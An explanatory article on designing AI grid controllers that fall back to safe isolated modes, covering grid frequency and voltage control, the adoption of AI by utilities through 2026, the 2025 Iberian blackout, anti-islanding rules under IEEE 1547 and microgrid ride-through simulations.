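# Designing AI grid controllers that fail into safe isolated modes

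## How a grid stays in balance and where AI takes part

An AI grid controller is software, at least partly trained on data, that helps run an electric power system. It may forecast demand, choose the output of power stations, or send charging schedules to thousands of batteries. For such a controller to fail safely, engineers must decide in advance what the equipment it controls will do when the communication link drops, or when there is reason to doubt the commands, the data or the controller's own decisions. A common choice is an isolated mode, in which the equipment ignores outside instructions and runs on local measurements and stored limits.

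"Isolated" can mean cut off from communications or electrically separated from the main grid, and either can happen without the other. A home battery that loses its internet link loses contact with its aggregator, the company or system that controls many small units together, but it is still wired to the grid. A hospital that has disconnected from the main grid and runs on its own generators is electrically separate, but its communications may still work. Engineers call the hospital's network an island, meaning a part of the network that stays energised after electrical separation from the main grid. Whether either condition is safe depends on how a grid keeps supply equal to demand and how quickly problems develop when they are unequal.

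### Frequency and inertia

The wires of an alternating-current grid store almost no energy, so generators must supply what customers draw, plus losses, at every moment. In a conventional power station, a turbine spins a synchronous machine, a generator whose rotation keeps step with the alternating voltage. All the synchronous machines on one grid turn in step, and their shared electrical speed is the grid's frequency, nominally 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and most of Asia and 60 Hz in North America.

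When customers draw more power than the turbines deliver, the difference comes from the kinetic energy of the spinning rotors, so the rotors slow down and the frequency falls across the whole grid. A surplus speeds the rotors up and raises the frequency. Any device connected to the grid can therefore detect an imbalance by measuring the frequency, without a communication link.

Inertia is the resistance of this spinning mass to a change of speed. Engineers express it as a constant H, in seconds: the time for which a machine's kinetic energy at normal speed could supply its full rated power. Machines with a total rating S thus hold an energy of H·S. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a small frequency change Δf away from the nominal value f0 changes the stored energy by about 2·H·S·Δf/f0. Setting the rate of that change equal to the power imbalance ΔP gives the rate of change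 of frequency:

df/dt = f0·ΔP / (2·H·S)

If a 50 Hz grid with 10 GW of machines and an inertia constant of H = 4 seconds suddenly loses 1 GW of supply, its frequency starts to fall at 50 × 1 / (2 × 4 × 10) = 0.625 Hz per second. With H = 2 seconds, the initial rate doubles to 1.25 Hz per second.

In continental Europe, automatic disconnection of customers begins at 49 Hz. If nothing responded, the first grid would reach that level in 1.6 seconds and the second in 0.8. (The formula gives only the initial rate of fall, which slows in practice as other equipment responds.) A dispatcher needs longer than that to read the alarm. A message over a good internet connection takes some tens of milliseconds each way and could arrive in time, but an aggregator that checks its devices once a minute would probably detect the event only after it was over. A small neural network can produce an output within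 milliseconds, while optimising a whole network may take seconds or minutes. The rules or settings that hold the frequency in the first second must therefore already be stored in the equipment. A central AI system can help beforehand, by choosing better settings or holding more reserve, and afterwards, during recovery.

### Droop, relays and load shedding

The oldest such rule is droop control. Each generator changes its output in proportion to the frequency error:

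ΔP / P_rated = −(1/d) · Δf / f0

Here d is the droop, often around 5%. At that value, a 5% fall in frequency would call for the generator's whole rated output, and smaller falls call for proportionally less. If all 10 GW of machines in the example have 5% droop and room to increase output, they make up the missing 1 GW, a tenth of their rating, once the frequency is 0.05 × 0.1 × 50 = 0.25 Hz low, and the grid settles at 49.75 Hz. The frequency first dips below that level because the valves of steam and water turbines take several seconds to move, whereas a battery can respond in a fraction of a second. The dip is deeper when the grid has less inertia.

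Droop stops the frequency from falling further but leaves it below 50 Hz. A slower central system, automatic generation control, then brings it back to 50 Hz over some minutes by sending new set-points to selected power stations. Automatic generation control stops working if communications fail. Droop is a natural fallback because it keeps working as long as the machines have headroom.

Protection relays measure current, voltage or frequency at one point and open a circuit breaker when the reading crosses a set limit. On a high-voltage line, the relay and breaker together typically clear a short circuit in about a tenth of a second. Other relays disconnect blocks of customers in steps as the frequency falls, to restore the balance for the rest. This is called load shedding. These relays need no information about the wider grid, but they can cut power to a hospital's neighbourhood as easily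 as to a car park unless planners have chosen the blocks well.

### Voltage and reactive power

Frequency is the same all over a grid, but voltage differs from street to street. It depends partly on reactive power, the power that swings back and forth between sources and the electric and magnetic fields of motors, cables and transformers without doing net work. For a source feeding active power P and reactive power Q into a line with resistance r and reactance x, the voltage rise is approximately

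ΔV ≈ (r·P + x·Q) / V

On high-voltage lines, reactance (x) is much larger than resistance (r), so operators control voltage mainly with reactive power. They must do this locally because reactive power does not travel far. On the low-voltage cables that serve houses, resistance is often larger. A rooftop solar system that exports 5 kW through 0.4 ohms at 230 volts raises the local voltage by nearly 9 volts, and adjusting its reactive power may do little to reduce that rise. A voltage controller that has lost its communication link can still measure the voltage at its own terminals, but it no longer receives readings from the far end of the street.

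### Two kinds of inverter

Solar panels and batteries produce direct current and connect to the grid through inverters, which are electronic converters with no spinning mass. A grid-following inverter measures the voltage at its terminals and injects current in sync with it. It needs an existing voltage to follow, so a street with only grid-following inverters cannot stay energised after losing the main grid. A grid-forming inverter sets voltage and frequency itself, and several of them can share a load by droop, much as generators do.

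If grid-following inverters with no added frequency response replace half of the spinning machines, H·S in the formula halves and the frequency falls twice as fast for the same loss. Grid-forming inverters backed by stored energy can imitate inertia, within limits. Their semiconductors tolerate only slightly more than the rated current, whereas a synchronous machine can deliver several times its rated current into a short circuit. An island that runs on inverters alone may therefore produce too little fault current for ordinary relays to detect a fault.

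### The control layers

These mechanisms form layers, which differ above all in how long they can wait.

| Layer | Time scale | What acts | Dependence on communication | Where AI fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Milliseconds | Relays, breakers, current limits in inverters | Mostly none | Fault detection, largely in research |
| Local control | Under a second to tens of seconds | Droop, voltage regulators, inverter settings | None for the basic rules | Learned voltage and frequency controllers, largely in research |
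| Dispatch | Minutes | Set-points for power stations, batteries and vehicle fleets; switching of lines | High | Dispatch, fleet scheduling, advice to operators |
| Planning | Hours and longer | Choice of plants to run, reserves, maintenance | High, but delay does little harm | Forecasts of demand, wind, sun and equipment failure |

AI has been adopted mostly at the bottom of this table, where there is time to check its output. In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (2025), Stewart, Yockey and colleagues at the Idaho National Laboratory expected slower models in the cloud to optimise the day ahead and faster ones inside controllers and meters to make fine adjustments. The meter maker Itron is preparing hardware for the faster models. It is adding Nvidia processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices at the edge of the grid, so that models can run on the devices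 and need less central computation. A model inside a meter can keep working if the meter loses its connection, though it may lack fresh data from elsewhere.

Researchers have studied reinforcement learning for the control tasks themselves. In this method, a program learns a control policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Stewart and colleagues list generation control, battery dispatch and network switching among its uses. They also warn that a bad policy or a manipulated input could push the grid past its limits, and that training in simulation is only as good as the grid model it relies on. One remedy they describe is a hybrid in which a neural network proposes an action and a physics-based check verifies it before the controller carries it out.

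### How far AI controlled grids by late 2026

A forecast or recommendation changes nothing on the network until a person acts on it. Under direct control, the software changes a set-point or opens a switch without a person approving each action. In their own accounts from 2025 and 2026, utilities and laboratories describe many advisory uses of AI and few cases of direct control. Stewart and colleagues judged in September 2025 that the industry was still cautious, for safety reasons, about fully autonomous grid optimisation.

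Examples from two American grid operators are consistent with that judgement. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, presented machine learning in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) as decision support that gives operators real-time recommendations. California's grid operator was piloting an assistant to help staff work through outage reports, many of them free text, which they had previously reviewed by hand.

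The Genesis Mission, the US government's large programme for AI in science, mostly fits this pattern. It had 297 projects by October 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The project closest to control-room work is a national AI platform for grid operators. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of nine laboratories involved, said in a news release (PNNL, 2026) that developers will train the model on grid control data, past disturbances and stress tests, and that operators will then test how well it supports planning, forecasting and decisions. One of the laboratory's technical leads gave the example of market decisions for which operators may have as little as three hours. Such decisions belong to the planning layer, and three hours is roughly 10,000 times as long as the fall in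 frequency worked out above.

Another Genesis project, led by Brookhaven Lab with $14.2 million, aims to build a model that can simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours to help plan the connection of new loads. Brookhaven Lab's *From Vision to Reality* reports that a related neural solver has passed validation on the layout of a real transmission grid. This is a useful test, but it involves much less than operating a grid. A University of Alaska Fairbanks project listed on the National Laboratory of the Rockies' (NLR) *Genesis Mission* page may go beyond planning. Its title refers to "Optimization Using Real-Time AI" for Alaskan utilities, which could mean advice or control.

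New York has gone furthest in asking utilities how they use AI. On 17 September 2026, its Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file an inventory of every use of AI in their operations within 60 days, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Utilities must then report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The commission's concerns include hallucinations, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". The uses named publicly around the time of the order were more modest. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it used AI for customer service, early detection of equipment problems, and inspection and mapping. The New York Power Authority had used AI to analyse drone images of vegetation.

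None of those uses operates a breaker or a battery, but the list comes from a spokesperson's email and may be incomplete. The commission's definition of an AI system covers predictions, recommendations and decisions, so the filings will show how much control utilities have handed over only if utilities specify which of these each system makes. That may be hard to reconstruct afterwards. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) thought most utilities could not establish what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

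Chinese accounts describe a deeper role for AI. A large model called Lingxi had worked in Shenzhen's dispatch centre for a year by September 2026, according to *国内首个超大城市电网调度大模型“天璇-灵曦”在深圳运行满周年* (2026), a report in China's Science and Technology Daily. The centre's distribution desk receives 20,000 to 30,000 alarm signals a day. Lingxi filters them before they reach the dispatchers, and one dispatcher's daily load fell from an average of 750 signals to fewer than 50. The model also checks operation tickets, the written switching instructions that staff must verify before carrying them out. It takes about ten seconds to do a check that took a person about half an hour.

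Both jobs count as advice, but they shift considerable practical authority to the software. Because the software chooses what dispatchers see, having a human decide is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. A dispatcher who sees 50 signals cannot act on one that the filter wrongly removed. If the filter fails completely, dispatchers face the full volume of signals again and may be out of practice at reading it.

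Lingxi has also moved closer to direct control. In 2026 it became part of the self-healing process on Shenzhen's 10-kilovolt network, in which automatic switches isolate a fault and restore supply to customers by another route. Successful restorations took 1.5 minutes on average, but the newspaper does not separate the model's contribution from that of the conventional automation. The model's load forecasts also feed the city's virtual power plant centre (a virtual power plant is a pool of small resources run as one). When the forecasts show an overload, the centre sends aggregators a request for a stated type and amount of capacity, and the aggregators adjust chargers, air conditioning and batteries. The account mentions no dispatcher approving the request, although it may leave that step out.

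The other Chinese example is a 10-gigawatt complex of hydropower, wind and solar in Sichuan. According to Xinhua's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026), an AI platform introduced there in July 2026 handles forecasting, dispatch, monitoring and trading, though "handles dispatch" could mean anything from drafting a schedule to executing it. The gains Xinhua reports are in forecasting. Analysing river inflow and planning operations around it takes about ten minutes, down from one to two hours, and forecasts are about 5% more accurate.

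In Europe, AI has been used longer for grid forecasting and simulation than for live control. The French transmission operator RTE has run competitions in which learning agents operate a simulated grid, switching lines and changing generator output to prevent overloads. Britain's system operator has brought machine-learning forecasts of solar output into its control room, where staff decide how to use them.

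As a precaution, Hydro-Québec in Canada has run its AI forecasting model alongside the older one so that people could investigate large disagreements. The utility will stop using the old model once it is confident in the new one, according to an interviewee quoted by Verdict. That would save effort, but it would also remove a fallback and the comparison that might show when the fallback is needed.

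The clearest American case of software acting on the network is in Louisiana, where the utility Entergy uses AI on smart-meter data to predict which distribution transformers are close to failure. Stewart and colleagues repeat a reported total of 536 prevented outages and more than 48,000 avoided outage minutes, which they credit to both automatic rerouting of power and crews replacing transformers before they failed. The replacements are ordinary maintenance, better targeted. Because the total combines both, it does not show how much the automatic switching contributed.

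Direct AI control at scale is most plausible in fleets of small devices, since nobody can approve each charging decision by hand. Xinhua reports that China's virtual power plants had a maximum adjustable capacity of 20.4 GW in mid-2026, and that AI schedules charging and discharging for connected vehicles within limits their owners choose. AI may control much less than the maximum at any moment. However, the full capacity is about twenty times the loss in the worked example, and it reaches the grid through equipment that depends on a communication link.

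## What counts as a safe state for a power system

When a fleet of batteries loses its communications link, each battery is usually instructed to enter a safe state, a condition in which a system can remain without causing unacceptable harm. The idea is easiest to apply to systems that become harmless when they stop, such as a lift that halts with its brakes on or a railway that turns all its signals red. It is harder to apply to an aircraft, which cannot stop in flight, or to a battery, which can stop safely itself but is part of a grid that has to keep running.

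### Fail-safe, fail-silent and fail-operational

A fail-safe system responds to a failure by moving to a harmless condition and staying there. A fail-silent system stops producing output. A fail-operational system keeps providing at least a reduced service. Suppose the software that schedules a home battery crashes. If the battery is fail-safe, it opens its switch and sits idle. If the software is fail-silent, it sends no more commands, and the inverter follows its own settings. If the battery is fail-operational, it keeps using droop control to adjust its output as the grid frequency changes.

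Engineers define "fail-operational" differently. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) found that some authors reserve the term for systems that keep their full service and call a reduced service "fail-degraded". Others, including the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, also apply "fail-operational" to systems that keep only a minimal level of service. The looser sense suits power systems because a device that has lost its schedule can rarely do everything it did before.

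Kopetz pointed out that a safe state is a condition of the controlled object, not of the computer. A controller may shut down cleanly and still leave a battery discharging into a damaged cable. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency, a component is fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and a stated situation, a restriction that Stolte and colleagues also report. For example, a relay that disconnects a solar plant may be fail-safe during a short circuit but harmful during a supply shortage.

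*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis et al., 2004) defines a system as fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. A failure is minor if its harm is similar in size to the benefit of correct service, and catastrophic if its harm is orders of magnitude larger. A single home battery easily meets this standard if it fails by stopping, since its owner loses perhaps a few hours of savings. A hundred thousand batteries that stop together may not meet it, even though each one behaves the same way.

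### Safe for whom

If a falling branch breaks the overhead line on a street, the repair crew needs any home battery there to stop feeding the street, because a line they believe is dead could kill someone. Standards commonly allow such a device two seconds to stop. The battery also needs to disconnect if the voltage climbs too high, to protect its own electronics and the neighbours' appliances. The household, which may include someone on a ventilator, needs its supply to continue. If the branch only brushes the line and causes a brief voltage dip, the wider grid needs the battery to stay connected and, if the frequency is falling, to increase its output.

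Extra hardware can settle some of these conflicts. A switch between the house and the street lets the battery supply the household while the line outside stays dead. But no switch can satisfy both the crew and the wider grid, because the battery has to be disconnected from the street's wires to protect the crew and connected to them to support the grid. The device has to detect which situation it is in. An engineer who specifies only "go to a safe state" leaves whoever writes the code to decide when the battery should disconnect.

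### The argument for isolating when in doubt

A tempting way to settle the matter is to disconnect whenever there is doubt. The argument has three premises:

1. A controller that has lost contact cannot know the state of the grid.
2. Isolating its device removes its influence on the grid.
3. Removing that influence does no harm.

So a controller in doubt should isolate its device.

The first premise is partly true. A cut-off controller can still measure local frequency and voltage, but it cannot detect whether a crew is working nearby or measure the voltage ten kilometres away. This lack of information also weakens the third premise, because the controller cannot determine whether the grid can do without its device.

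The second premise holds once a device has disconnected, since a disconnected battery cannot carry out a bad command. But disconnecting is itself a large action. When a 100 MW plant disconnects, the flow on every line around it changes at once. The premise is weaker still if "isolating" means only that the device stops accepting commands, because a device that holds its last setting continues to affect the grid. During the Iberian blackout of 2025, a direct-current link from Spain to France was running at constant power, a mode that operators had chosen earlier that day. It kept exporting after Spain had begun to run short of generation, and it was the last connection to open.

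The third premise holds unless others rely on the device for power or for help controlling voltage, and the same blackout shows how badly it can fail when they do.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and about 55 million people lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, appointed 49 experts to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes the first European blackout caused by overvoltage. Protection relays, acting on local measurements and stored limits, disconnected much of the generation that was lost. An AI-controlled device in an isolated mode would act on the same kinds of information.

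Operators had spent part of the previous half hour damping two oscillations, in which power swung back and forth across the network. According to *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026), they reconnected ten lines, reduced exports to France and switched off some shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. The oscillations subsided, but these measures tended to raise the voltage. From 12:32:00, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, and another 208 MW of smaller plants tripped for unknown reasons. Net demand on local networks rose by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar systems disconnected, and three larger losses followed.

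| Time | Generation lost | What disconnected |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW | Wind and solar plants behind one transformer near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW | Wind and solar plants in five provinces, within about a second |

Each loss pushed the voltage higher, partly because the plants had been holding it down by absorbing reactive power, and they stopped when they disconnected. They had absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their active output. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) gives their power factor as between 0.98 and 1. At 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 megavars (the unit of reactive power) for each megawatt it produces, so the plants near Granada would have absorbed up to 72 megavars, and the three groups together up to about 400.

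The other reason lies in the lines. A high-voltage line produces reactive power through its capacitance and absorbs it through its inductance, so its net production is roughly

Q = b·V² − x·I²

where V is the voltage, I is the current, and b and x are constants of the line. When plants at one end shut down, less current flows. A 20% fall in current cuts the absorption by 36%, while production stays the same or grows with the voltage. The surplus reactive power raises the voltage, more relays reach their limits, and more plants disconnect.

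Small solar systems added to the voltage rise when they disconnected, although disconnecting probably helped on their own streets. When a rooftop system stops exporting, the voltage on its street falls and the street draws more power from the transmission grid. In a region that exports power, this leaves less to send over the long lines, so their voltage rises. ENTSO-E includes this effect among the causes of the blackout. An inverter could therefore have measured a better voltage at its own terminals while contributing to the collapse.

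By 12:33:19 so much generation had disconnected that the frequency was falling and the Iberian peninsula was losing synchronism with the rest of Europe. Automatic load shedding began, as it should when supply falls short. But the customers it disconnected had been absorbing reactive power and drawing current through the lines, so cutting them off raised the voltage further. EPRI notes that disconnecting either customers or power stations worsens an overvoltage. The load shedding worked as its designers intended, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, but they had designed it for shortages of generation. It was probably not decisive, since Bialek reports that blocking it would not have prevented the blackout. More spinning mass would not have kept Iberia synchronised with Europe either, according to the panel's report, as quoted in the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections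 From the Iberian Blackout* (2026).

### Limits and settings

Spanish rules allowed the 400-kilovolt (kV) grid to run at up to 435 kV, whereas the limit in most of Europe is 420 kV. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service, according to Power Magazine. The margin between the highest permitted grid voltage and the voltage at which generators could disconnect was therefore either zero or 5 kV. EPRI found that the voltage sometimes rose by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds. At that rate, it would cross a 5 kV margin within ten seconds. Operators had unused shunt reactors that could have absorbed reactive power, but they had to connect them manually and did not have time.

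Even this narrow margin does not explain the first disconnections, because transmission voltages stayed below 435 kV until 12:33:18, according to Bialek. ENTSO-E found that many protection settings "diverged from applicable requirements or were not aligned with system needs". Some thresholds were too low, and some relays tripped with no delay to let a brief spike pass.

The two problems ENTSO-E found need different remedies. Inspectors can find a setting that breaks the rules by checking it against them. A setting that obeys the rules but still harms the grid is harder to find, because someone has to study what happens when many devices use it. The loss near Granada may have involved the second problem. The plants there were on a 220 kV network connected to the 400 kV grid through a transformer. EPRI thinks the voltage most likely rose faster than the transformer could adjust, so the 220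 kV side went too high while the 400 kV side was still within limits. If so, the relay responded to a real overvoltage, protecting nearby equipment but weakening the grid.

Two Spanish utilities, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review, and they have an interest in explanations that lie outside their power stations. But the mechanism is consistent with the panel's criticism of voltage control in the local networks that connect generators. Better evidence may never appear, because some plant owners had no fault recordings to give the panel, according to extracts in WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026). The cause of most of the trips in the 928 MW group remains unknown. The evidence that disconnections drove the collapse is strong, but it is much less clear how many of them came from wrong settings.

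One disconnection that day clearly helped. At 12:33:21, relays opened the alternating-current lines between Spain and France because the two grids were no longer synchronized, and the disturbance spread no further into Europe. The third premise held here for the grid north of the Pyrenees, which could run without Spain.

A better fallback might have been for solar and wind plants to help control voltage. Plants above 1 MW do this in Portugal, where no generation tripped before 12:33:18. The comparison isn't clean, because Portugal also keeps its voltage below 420 kV. Still, a plant can absorb more reactive power as the voltage rises without a communication link, using only a local measurement and a stored curve. Spain has since begun to authorise renewable plants to work this way.

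The argument for isolation is a good reason to stop following commands from a controller that may be faulty, but a much weaker reason to disconnect the device from the grid. An AI scheduler should usually be fail-silent, so that it sends nothing when it cannot be trusted, and the battery or solar plant it controls should be fail-operational, so that it keeps running after a fault.

### The case for disconnecting

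Relays disconnect equipment because high voltage can damage it beyond repair, as Pablo Duenas-Martinez of the MIT Energy Initiative explains in an interview by Stauffer, in *3 Questions*. He considers 12 hours a quick recovery for so large a blackout. Portugal's grid was back by 00:22 the next morning and Spain's by about 04:00. Operators could not have restored supply so quickly if they had first needed to replace transformers, since a large one can take more than a year to obtain. A plant that stayed connected despite the high voltage might have caused that delay.

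This justifies disconnecting before damage occurs, but not disconnecting well below the damaging voltage, or instantly when the equipment could tolerate another second or two. It also affects how regulators should widen the margin. They could require plants to stay connected at higher voltages or lower the grid's normal operating voltage. According to Duenas-Martinez, Spain's upper limit is already very near the level at which equipment may be damaged, so the first option would use up the remaining protection. The panel recommended the second, with a return to the usual European ceiling of 420 kV, which would give a margin of 15 to 20 kV if the disconnection thresholds stayed the same. In April 2026 the Spanish operator was still studying the change.

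### A test for a proposed safe state

Before calling a fallback safe, a designer should be able to say who it is safe for, how long it stays safe, and how many other controllers can fall back the same way before it stops being safe.

If 200,000 home batteries are each charging at 5 kW when the link to their aggregator fails, the simplest fallback is for them to stop charging. This is safe for the household, the battery and any repair crew, and each battery can remain idle for days. But it is unsafe for the grid if all the batteries stop at once, because 1 GW of demand disappears. On the 10 GW grid with H = 4 seconds from the earlier example, the frequency would start to rise at 0.625 Hz per second. Large data centres have the same effect when they switch to their own backup supply at the same moment.

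Suppose instead that the batteries keep charging at 5 kW and adjust to local frequency and voltage. This avoids the sudden loss of demand, and in an overvoltage the charging helps by keeping current flowing in the lines. But a battery with 10 kWh of free capacity is full after two hours, and if most of the fleet started with similar room, most of it will stop charging at about the same time. The designer therefore has to specify how charging ends, for example with a gradual reduction that begins at a different time in each house.

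For voltage, the designer also has to count the devices region by region. Before the blackout, Spain as a whole had enough conventional generators running to meet the recommended ratio to renewables, according to Duenas-Martinez, but the south had only one running. A battery fleet that might pass the test if spread evenly across the country could fail it if concentrated around Seville.

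## Islands: when a cut-off section must shut down and when it may run

When a breaker opens between a neighbourhood and the main grid, solar panels and batteries on the neighbourhood's side may keep its wires live. If nobody planned for this, the section is an unintentional island, and the devices must detect it and stop feeding it. If engineers designed the section to run alone, it is an intentional island, and its equipment should keep supplying customers. *Microgrid Systems* (Manson, Ravikumar and Raghupathula, 2016) lists both responses to island detection, in which the control system either shuts the generators down or changes how they run so that the section survives. Designers must choose between these beforehand, because a controller's measurements at the moment of separation do not show whether the section has working protection or whether a repair crew expects its wires to be dead.

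### The two-second rule

In the United States, IEEE 1547-2018, a standard of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is the main technical rule for distributed energy resources (DERs), the small generators and batteries connected to local networks. Clause 8.1 requires a DER in an unintentional island to detect the island, stop energising the network and trip, all within two seconds. The utility and the DER's operator can agree to extend the limit to as much as five seconds.

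"Cease to energise" means to stop delivering active power and to limit the exchange of reactive power. A battery may keep charging, according to the definitions in *Bulk Power System Reliability Perspectives on the Adoption of IEEE 1547-2018* (2023), a guideline from NERC, the body that oversees grid reliability in North America. "Trip" means to block an immediate return to service. The default wait is five minutes, according to *A Primer on the Unintentional Islanding Protection Requirement in IEEE Std 1547-2018* (Narang, Gonzalez and Ingram, 2022).

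The best-known reason for the rule is the safety of line crews, but the measured evidence for it is weaker than its reputation suggests. A 2002 study for the International Energy Agency put the risk of electric shock from islanded solar systems at about one in a billion per person per year, against an existing risk of about one in a million. But the study assumed that the risk is well managed, for example by crews who test a line before working on it, a routine that firefighters and passers-by near a fallen wire don't have. Narang and colleagues, who summarise the study, found no newer one.

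Damage to equipment is the other main concern. Most inverters are not designed to hold voltage and frequency without the grid, so appliances in the island may receive power outside their limits. Reclosers can cause more violent damage. These switches open when they detect a fault, wait for it to clear and close again, often within a second. If the street has stayed live in the meantime, its voltage may have drifted out of step with the main grid. An island running 0.5 Hz fast gains half a cycle every second, so a recloser that closes after one second would join two opposite voltages, with twice the normal peak voltage between them. Motors on the street would be forced back into step almost instantly, which can damage shafts and pumps.

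The two-second rule does not prevent damage from reclosing when the recloser acts within one second, so Clause 8.1 also requires suitable means of preventing it. Utilities can make the recloser wait longer, block it from closing onto a live line, or disable automatic reclosing. Each option can leave customers without power for longer after a brief fault, such as a branch brushing the line.

### How a device detects that the grid has gone

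The simplest method is passive. The inverter measures the voltage and frequency at its terminals and shuts down if they leave a permitted range. This works when local supply and local load differ at the moment of separation. Suppose that inverters deliver a constant power P_DER to loads that behave like resistors and draw P_load at the nominal voltage V0. Once the grid has gone, the loads can absorb only what the inverters supply, so the voltage settles at

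V / V0 = √(P_DER / P_load)

If the inverters supply half the load, the voltage falls to 71% of nominal, which any relay would detect. At 95% of the load, it falls only to 97%, which is within ordinary variation.

Frequency behaves differently in such an island than on the main grid. Grid-following inverters now follow a voltage that their own current produces, and the frequency drifts until the reactive power of the load matches what the inverters and any capacitors provide. Allahmoradi, Wheeler and colleagues, in *Screening and Guidelines for Unintentional Islanding Protection in Distributed Energy Resources*, give the range of reactive mismatch ΔQ within which the frequency stays between 56.5 and 62 Hz, the standard's default trip limits:

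Qf·(1 − (60/56.5)²) ≤ ΔQ / P_load ≤ Qf·(1 − (60/62)²)

Qf, the quality factor, measures how strongly the load's inductance and capacitance resonate. With Qf = 1, the limits are −12.8% and +6.3%. Passive detection can therefore miss an island only if generation and load nearly match in both active and reactive power. Engineers call this range the non-detection zone.

Active detection shrinks the zone by having the inverter make small disturbances and check whether the network responds. In one common method, an inverter that measures a frequency slightly above nominal tries to push it higher. The main grid is too large for the inverter to shift its frequency, but in an island the frequency rises and soon crosses a trip limit.

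In *Islanding Procedures and Associated Impacts for Transmission Connected Inverter Resources*, Graham, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2023) simulated a larger inverter plant cut off together with a load. When only the plant's active power matched the load, the frequency collapsed to about 82% of nominal, far outside the limits. When reactive power matched as well, the frequency stayed within 0.3% of nominal and the voltage within 2%, and the island would have run indefinitely. Adding an active islanding-detection method drove the frequency below 95% of nominal, low enough for an ordinary relay to trip the plant.

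More sensitive passive relays, such as those that trip on the rate of change of frequency, can trip too early. In the same simulations with one plant, they did so in 14 of 16 cases, usually when the first of two breakers opened and the plant was still connected to the grid. Similar relays disconnected an estimated 350 MW of small generators in Britain during the disturbance of August 2019, when the grid was already short of supply.

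Active methods can disturb a healthy grid if they push too hard, and methods from different manufacturers can work against each other. According to Allahmoradi and colleagues, Sandia National Laboratories found that the risk of a lasting island stays low if at least 66% of the inverters use the most effective methods. The risk rises sharply once rotating generators make up more than about 40% of the local DER capacity, because a spinning machine holds frequency steady by itself.

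The most dependable method is direct transfer trip, in which equipment at the substation signals the DER to disconnect when the breaker opens. Running a dedicated link to every small generator is expensive, so utilities usually reserve it for lines where an island looks plausible, though their thresholds differ. Dominion Energy sets its threshold at generation equal to 33% of load, while Pepco uses 80% of minimum load. Allahmoradi and colleagues propose starting a detailed review at 66% of minimum load for inverters and 33% for rotating machines. Their method leaves out grid-forming inverters, which is a serious gap because a grid-forming battery provides the steady voltage that most accidental islands lack.

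Another arrangement sends a permissive signal along the power line, and the DER may run only while it receives the signal. If the signal stops, the DER must shut down, even if only the transmitter has failed. A controller must therefore treat the loss of this signal differently from the loss of a charging schedule, when it should usually continue with stored settings.

AI scheduling may make the hardest islands to detect, those where generation matches load, more common. A 2002 study quoted by Narang and colleagues put the chance of a balanced street losing its grid connection at "virtually zero". But that study looked at solar panels, whose output nobody adjusted to match the load. A scheduler that charges home batteries at midday to keep solar power on the street brings the exchange with the grid close to zero. Reactive power would also have to match, so the risk may still be small, but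 the old estimates are no longer enough to show that.

### Leaving quickly and staying connected

The same standard requires DERs to stay connected during brief dips or rises in voltage or frequency, which is called ride-through. The Iberian blackout showed that a grid can collapse when too many plants disconnect. Ride-through is hard to combine with shutting down islands because a distant fault and the loss of the grid can produce similar readings in the first few tenths of a second. An inverter that disconnects too readily weakens the grid, but one that waits too long may keep a cut-off street energized.

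IEEE 1547-2018 resolves the conflict by giving tripping requirements priority over ride-through and allowing a DER to stop riding through once it has detected an unintentional island. However, NERC points out that a DER that disconnects because of a false detection still violates the ride-through requirement. A manufacturer therefore cannot satisfy the standard by making the detector as sensitive as possible.

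Ride-through also makes passive detection harder, because it requires wider limits. These make the non-detection zone larger than it would be with narrow limits, though smaller than the voltage formula above suggests. By that formula, an inverter that trips quickly only below 45% of nominal voltage could miss an island in which it supplied a fifth of the load. But the inverter could not keep delivering constant power at that voltage, because doing so would take more than twice its rated current. In laboratory tests with ride-through switched on, inverters still stopped within about 0.7 seconds, although some simulated islands with mixed equipment lasted more than two seconds.

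### Microgrids on a weak grid

A microgrid is a group of local sources and loads that can run connected to the main grid or separated from it. For a hospital or data centre with a microgrid, staying connected during a disturbance can be dangerous because the disturbance may bring down the site's own generators before the site separates.

In *Ride-through and Stability of Critical Facility Microgrids Connected to Weak Power Systems* (2026), Montoya, Matos and colleagues simulated a 2.5 MVA site with two diesel generators, solar panels and a battery. The site's grid connection had a short-circuit ratio, the grid's fault capacity relative to the site's size, of 2.2. Engineers usually consider a connection weak if this ratio is below about 3. The researchers simulated several grid disturbances, with the breaker at the connection point following ride-through settings from IEEE 1547. When the site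 blacked out, they repeated the run with the breaker opening early, after 0.12 seconds.

| Disturbance on the grid | Breaker follows ride-through settings | Breaker opens early |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of spinning generation lost | Site stays connected | Not needed |
| 30% lost | Diesels ride through, then form a stable island | Not needed |
| 35% lost | Full blackout | Diesels form a stable island |
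| Fault halves the voltage for 0.16 seconds | Full blackout | Diesels form a stable island |
| 30% lost, short-circuit ratio reduced to 1.83 | Full blackout | Diesels form a stable island |

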